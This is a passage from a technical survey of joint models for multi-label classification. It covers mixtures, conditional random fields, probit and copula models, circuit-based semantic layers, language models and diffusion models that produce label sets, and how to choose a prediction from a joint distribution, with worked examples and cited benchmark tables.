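Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Bernoulli Mixtures for Multi-label Classification*, train such a model by expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step calculates how much each component accounts for each training example. Suppose there are two equally weighted components, and the first gives red a probability of 0.8 and green 0.3, while the second gives red 0.3 and green 0.8. For a photograph labelled red only, the components give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.3 ×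 0.2 = 0.06, so the first accounts for 0.56/0.62, or about 90%, of the example. The second step uses these shares as example weights to retrain a binary classifier for each label in each component and a multi-class classifier that predicts the component. Components that start out identical stay identical, so they must differ when training begins.

Li and colleagues use dynamic programming to find the most probable label combination without examining every one. Their model is the ordinary factorised output when it has one component, and becomes a label powerset when it has one for every label combination.

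A mixture gives a combination zero probability only if every component with a positive weight does. To rule out forbidden combinations, each of these components must therefore give all of them zero probability, and the support theorem applies to each component separately. Representing "exactly one of n labels" can require up to n components. If 20 labels follow an even-parity rule and all the permitted combinations occur, the mixture needs 524,288 components. A chain handles the same rule easily if its last classifier can compute parity. The mixture's output layer also grows with the number of components, K. For the 8,921 hospital codes and an encoder with 768 features, the output layer needs about 69 million parameters with ten components, compared with 6.9 million with one.

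### Conditional random fields and energy-based models

A conditional random field scores whole label combinations. The common version adds a term for each pair of labels to the usual per-label scores:

P(y | x) = exp( Σ_i s_i y_i + Σ_(i<j) t_ij y_i y_j ) / Z(x)

Here t_ij is positive if including labels i and j together raises a combination's score, and negative if it lowers the score. The normalising sum Z(x) in the denominator adds the exponentials for all 2^n label combinations so that the probabilities sum to one.

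For the ambiguous light, scores of 10 for each lamp and −20 for the pair give "red only" and "green only" a probability of 0.49998 each. The model can also describe dependence that no rule captures. Park and Read write out the two-label case, in which the pair term is

t_12 = log [ P(both) · P(neither) / ( P(first only) · P(second only) ) ]

If two labels are both present with probability 0.4, both absent with probability 0.4, and each present alone with probability 0.1, the pair term is log 16 ≈ 2.77. The pair term is zero exactly when the labels are independent.

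Pair terms can't represent every distribution over three or more labels. In the hallway with two switches and a lamp, every pair of labels is independent, so the best pairwise model sets all the pair terms to zero and does no better than the factorised output. A term for all three labels would capture the dependence, but the number of possible terms grows very quickly with the number of labels per term.

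The normalising sum makes training expensive. The derivative of log P(y | x) with respect to t_ij is

y_i y_j − P(y_i = 1, y_j = 1 | x)

where the probability is the model's own. Computing it exactly means summing over all combinations, more than a million for 20 labels, for every training example at every step. If the pair terms link the labels in a line or a tree, the sum takes time proportional to n, but the model then leaves out most pairs. Finding the joint mode doesn't require Z(x), since all combinations for an input share it, but it still requires a search.

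Energy-based models replace the sum in the exponent with a neural network that scores the input and a label combination together. This can capture dependence among any number of labels, but Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that the scores are no longer normalised probabilities and that prediction is slow.

Li and colleagues compared several joint models in 2016, all built on logistic regression. The table gives the percentage of label combinations that each model predicted exactly for scene photographs, news articles and web photographs.

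| Model | Scene | RCV1 news | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 51.5 | 40.4 | 24.7 |
| Chain, greedy | 62.9 | 48.2 | 26.0 |
| Chain, beam search with 15 paths | 64.8 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Conditional random field | 68.8 | 46.4 | 26.4 |
| Label powerset | 68.1 | 50.2 | 26.6 |
| Mixture | 69.7 | 49.9 | 27.3 |

The mixture did best on the two photograph collections, but it barely differed from a label powerset on the news articles. The gap on Scene is probably large because nearly every picture there has exactly one of six labels, and separate thresholds often assign none. These results predate modern encoders and are now mainly of historical interest.

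### Probit and copula models

A copula adds dependence between labels without changing the per-label probabilities. Park and Read describe it with random thresholds. For each label i, the model draws a number U_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and assigns the label if U_i is below p_i. If the numbers are independent, this gives the factorised output. If they are correlated, each label still has probability p_i, but the labels depend on each other.

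The usual way to obtain correlated numbers is to draw correlated normal variables and convert each one to its quantile, which gives the multivariate probit model. For two labels with probabilities of 0.5, the probability that both are present is

1/4 + arcsin(τ) / (2π)

where τ is the correlation between the normal variables. A correlation of 0.81 gives 0.4, which reproduces the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A correlation of −1 gives 0, so exactly one label is present, as with the ambiguous light.

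The model can't represent three lamps when only one can be on at a time. Two labels exclude each other completely only if their normal variables have a correlation of −1, which makes one variable the mirror image of the other. If the variables for green and yellow both mirror the one for red, they are equal, so green and yellow can't exclude each other. The model also can't represent the two switches and the lamp. Each pair of those labels is independent, so all the correlations must be zero, which would make the lamp independent of the two switches together.

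Each pair of labels adds one correlation, which can be constant or depend on the input. The probability of a full combination of n labels is an n-dimensional integral. For more than a few labels, the integral has no simple formula, so programs estimate it by simulation.

Zhang and colleagues compared HyperLabel with MPVAE, a probit model from 2020. They used the F-measure computed for each example, which depends on the joint distribution. On Delicious, a dataset of web bookmarks, MPVAE tied with HyperLabel's factorised output at 0.361. It scored lower on the other six datasets. The probit layer clearly did not guarantee better label sets, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the two models have different encoders.

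### Circuits that exclude inadmissible combinations

The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues combines a joint distribution with logical rules:

P(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x)

The network supplies q, a distribution over all label combinations. The function c(y) is 1 if a combination obeys the rules and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. A forbidden combination therefore always has probability zero. In the full version, c can also depend on the input.

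Even a factorised q gives dependent labels once the combinations that break a rule are removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled. Take the rule "not both red and green", and let q give each lamp a probability of 0.99. Removing "both" leaves 0.0099 for each lamp alone and 0.0001 for neither. After rescaling, "red only" and "green only" each have a probability of 0.497, so the overall probability of red falls from the network's 0.99 to 0.497. If the rule is that exactly one of n labels applies, rescaling a factorised q gives P(only i) proportional to exp(s_i), where s_i is the logit for label i. This is the softmax function.

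The difficulty is again the normalising sum, and circuits are a way of computing it quickly. A circuit is a network whose units only add and multiply. For "not both red and green", one circuit is

(red off) × (green on or off) + (red on) × (green off)

Replacing each statement with its probability gives the probability under q that the rule holds. With a probability of 0.5 for each lamp, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A single pass is enough because the parts of each product concern different labels and the parts of the sum concern the same labels. The parts of the sum can also never both be true. This property, called determinism, makes it possible to find the joint mode exactly.

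A program translates the rules into a circuit once, before training. The risk is that complicated rules can produce an enormous circuit. If the circuits for q and c are built in compatible ways, the time for each input is at most proportional to the product of their sizes. Ahmed and colleagues train the whole network by ordinary maximum likelihood. To make q richer, they use a mixture of factorised distributions or add more sum units. Finding the exact joint mode then generally takes too much computation, so they approximate it.

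Their main test in 2022 used the 12×12 game maps on which a network has to mark the cheapest path. The table gives percentages.

| Output layer | Whole path correct | Single labels correct | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 55.0 | 97.7 | 56.9 |
| Factorised, trained with semantic loss | 59.4 | 97.7 | 61.2 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2 | 96.3 | 100 |

The new layer both enforces the rules and models dependence among valid paths. Most of the gain may come from enforcing the rules, since CASPER achieved a similar gain on maps of this size without a joint distribution, although on a slightly different measure.

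Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with the "Max" layer of Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz on 12 datasets with label hierarchies. Both layers always obey the hierarchy, so this test is more informative about the joint distribution. Ahmed and colleagues' layer got a higher share of label combinations fully correct on 11 datasets, including one of microalgae pictures, where the share rose from 48.2% to 58.7%. The share of single labels it got correct was slightly lower on all but one of the 12.

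In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) extend the method to ontologies, which define the kinds of things in a field and how they can be related. In one of their examples, only artists can influence artists. A network that reads biographies might give a probability of 0.34 to the claim that the record company Dischord Records influenced the band The Smiths. A semantic probabilistic layer would give it zero. Lazzari et al. report that their classifiers made consistent predictions more reliably than ordinary networks, with similar or better accuracy.

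### Language models that write label lists

A language model that labels a photograph "sky, sea" is in effect a classifier chain. It generates "sky" given the photograph, then "sea" given the photograph and "sky", and then ends the list. Such a model can represent any dependence between labels, and a developer can use it without training an output layer.

The probabilities a language model assigns as it lists labels are easy to misread. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they listed emotions and moral themes in short texts. At each step, the larger and fine-tuned models usually gave one label a probability near 1 and the rest probabilities near 0. Even when the list continued, the second most probable label was often not the next one listed; on a set of tweets,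 it was not in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether the model was about to stop.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models classify one label at a time and that the step probabilities don't reflect their confidence. The second conclusion is sound, but a perfect chain would show much the same pattern. A step probability is the chance that a label comes next in the list. If a model always writes "sky" before "sea", then "sea" has a probability of 0 at the first step even when the picture certainly shows both. For the ambiguous light, "green" should start as a close second to "red" and drop to zero once the model has written "red". The probability of "sea" as a label is the total probability of all lists that contain it, which a program can estimate by generating many lists and finding the fraction that include "sea".

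Ma and colleagues compared quicker estimates with the share of human annotators who chose each label. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model on seven groups of emotions and six moral themes. The error is the sum of the absolute differences over all labels, and F1 is computed for each text.

| Source of the per-label probabilities | Emotions: error | Emotions: F1 | Moral themes: error | Moral themes: F1 |
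|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, compared with the option "none" | 4.71 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| The written list, taken as certain | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Highest probability at any step | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| A separate question about each label | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| The written list after fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on the same task | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

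BERT did best on every measure, though it is much smaller than Llama 3. Llama 3 did better on one dataset when it wrote a list of labels, and on another when it was asked about each label separately. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and was the only large language model tested, so newer ones may do better.

A list also has an order, which a label set lacks. *Adapting RNN Sequence Prediction Model to Multi-label Set Prediction* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines the probability of a set as the sum of the probabilities of all its orderings. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.40 to the list "sky", 0.30 to "sky, sea" and 0.25 to "sea, sky". The most probable list is "sky", but the most probable set is sky and sea, at 0.55. A set of k labels has k! orderings, so the exact sum is practical only for small sets.

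Models fine-tuned to write out label sets can do well. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) compares T5, an older language model fine-tuned to write the labels as text, with RoBERTa, which had one sigmoid per label. On a dataset with 28 emotion labels, T5 reached a micro-F1 of 57.1 and a macro-F1 of 44.5, against 43.3 and 9.1 for RoBERTa. On Reuters news, T5 reached 93.0 and 85.1, against 89.4 and 77.6. The models differ in more than their outputs, and RoBERTa trained for only two passes through the data, so its macro-F1 of 9.1 may reflect a weak baseline. Kumar did not report T5's results on the other four datasets because its written answers were too unreliable.

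### Diffusion over labels

A masked diffusion model starts with every label hidden. At each step it predicts all the hidden labels from the input and the visible labels, then reveals some of them. Predictions within a step are independent, but later steps depend on the labels already revealed. For the ambiguous light, the model can reveal the red label first, which is on with probability 0.5, and this determines the green label. Revealing both labels in one step would give the factorised output again. Revealing one label at a time amounts to a chain with a flexible order. Revealing several at once is faster but ignores any dependence among them.

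van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use this process to learn labels from rules. They keep the independence assumption within each step, which makes training practical for many labels, and leave it to the sequence of steps to capture the dependence. They report the best accuracy among comparable neurosymbolic methods, along with well-calibrated probabilities, on tasks that include path planning and rule-based driving.

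Kumar's results with general-purpose diffusion language models are less encouraging. He gave LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, a document and a list of labels with a hidden yes-or-no answer for each. The model predicted yes for the first label on the list for 99.4% of the emotion texts and for every Reuters article. When he changed the order of the labels, the same happened with whichever label came first. Asking about each label in its own prompt removed this error and raised macro-F1 on Reuters from 10.9 to 38.2, while micro-F1 stayed almost the same (41.6 and 40.6).

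Kumar then tried to model dependence between the labels. Starting from the separate answers, he queried the model about each label again, with the current answers for the other labels in the prompt, and kept the more probable value. This lowered the F1 scores whether he started from the biased answers or the corrected ones. He suggests two possible reasons. Improving one answer can make the others less plausible, so the whole set may get worse, and a prompt full of yes-or-no answers differs from the model's training text. His experiments don't separate these explanations. He recommends scoring every label separately.

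### Choosing an answer from a joint model

A prediction still has to be chosen from the joint distribution. Most of these models return the most probable combination of labels, or something close to it, which suits subset 0/1 loss but not necessarily other measures. This is probably why the semantic probabilistic layer got more whole paths right on the game maps but fewer individual labels. That trade-off is a good one for someone who needs a usable path.

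Li and colleagues' comparison shows the effect of the decision rule more directly because it included ensembles of chains that voted in two ways. When the chains voted on each label separately, they got 60.6% of the label combinations right on Scene and 46.5% on the news articles. When they voted on whole combinations, they got 63.1% and 49.2%. On the web photographs, both methods got 26.0%.

The same model can be used for several losses by computing the right quantity for each. A mixture gives the probability of label i directly as Σ_k π_k p_ik, and a circuit gives it with one more pass. For a chain or a diffusion model, one can estimate this probability by sampling many label combinations and counting how often the label appears. To maximise the F-measure, one can score each candidate label set against all the samples and keep the set with the highest average.

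Even a perfect joint model can perform worse than separate classifiers if its decision rule doesn't suit the loss. In the example with A, B and C, a chain that has learned the joint distribution perfectly but always returns its mode predicts A alone, which gives a higher Hamming loss than three separate classifiers with correct probabilities.
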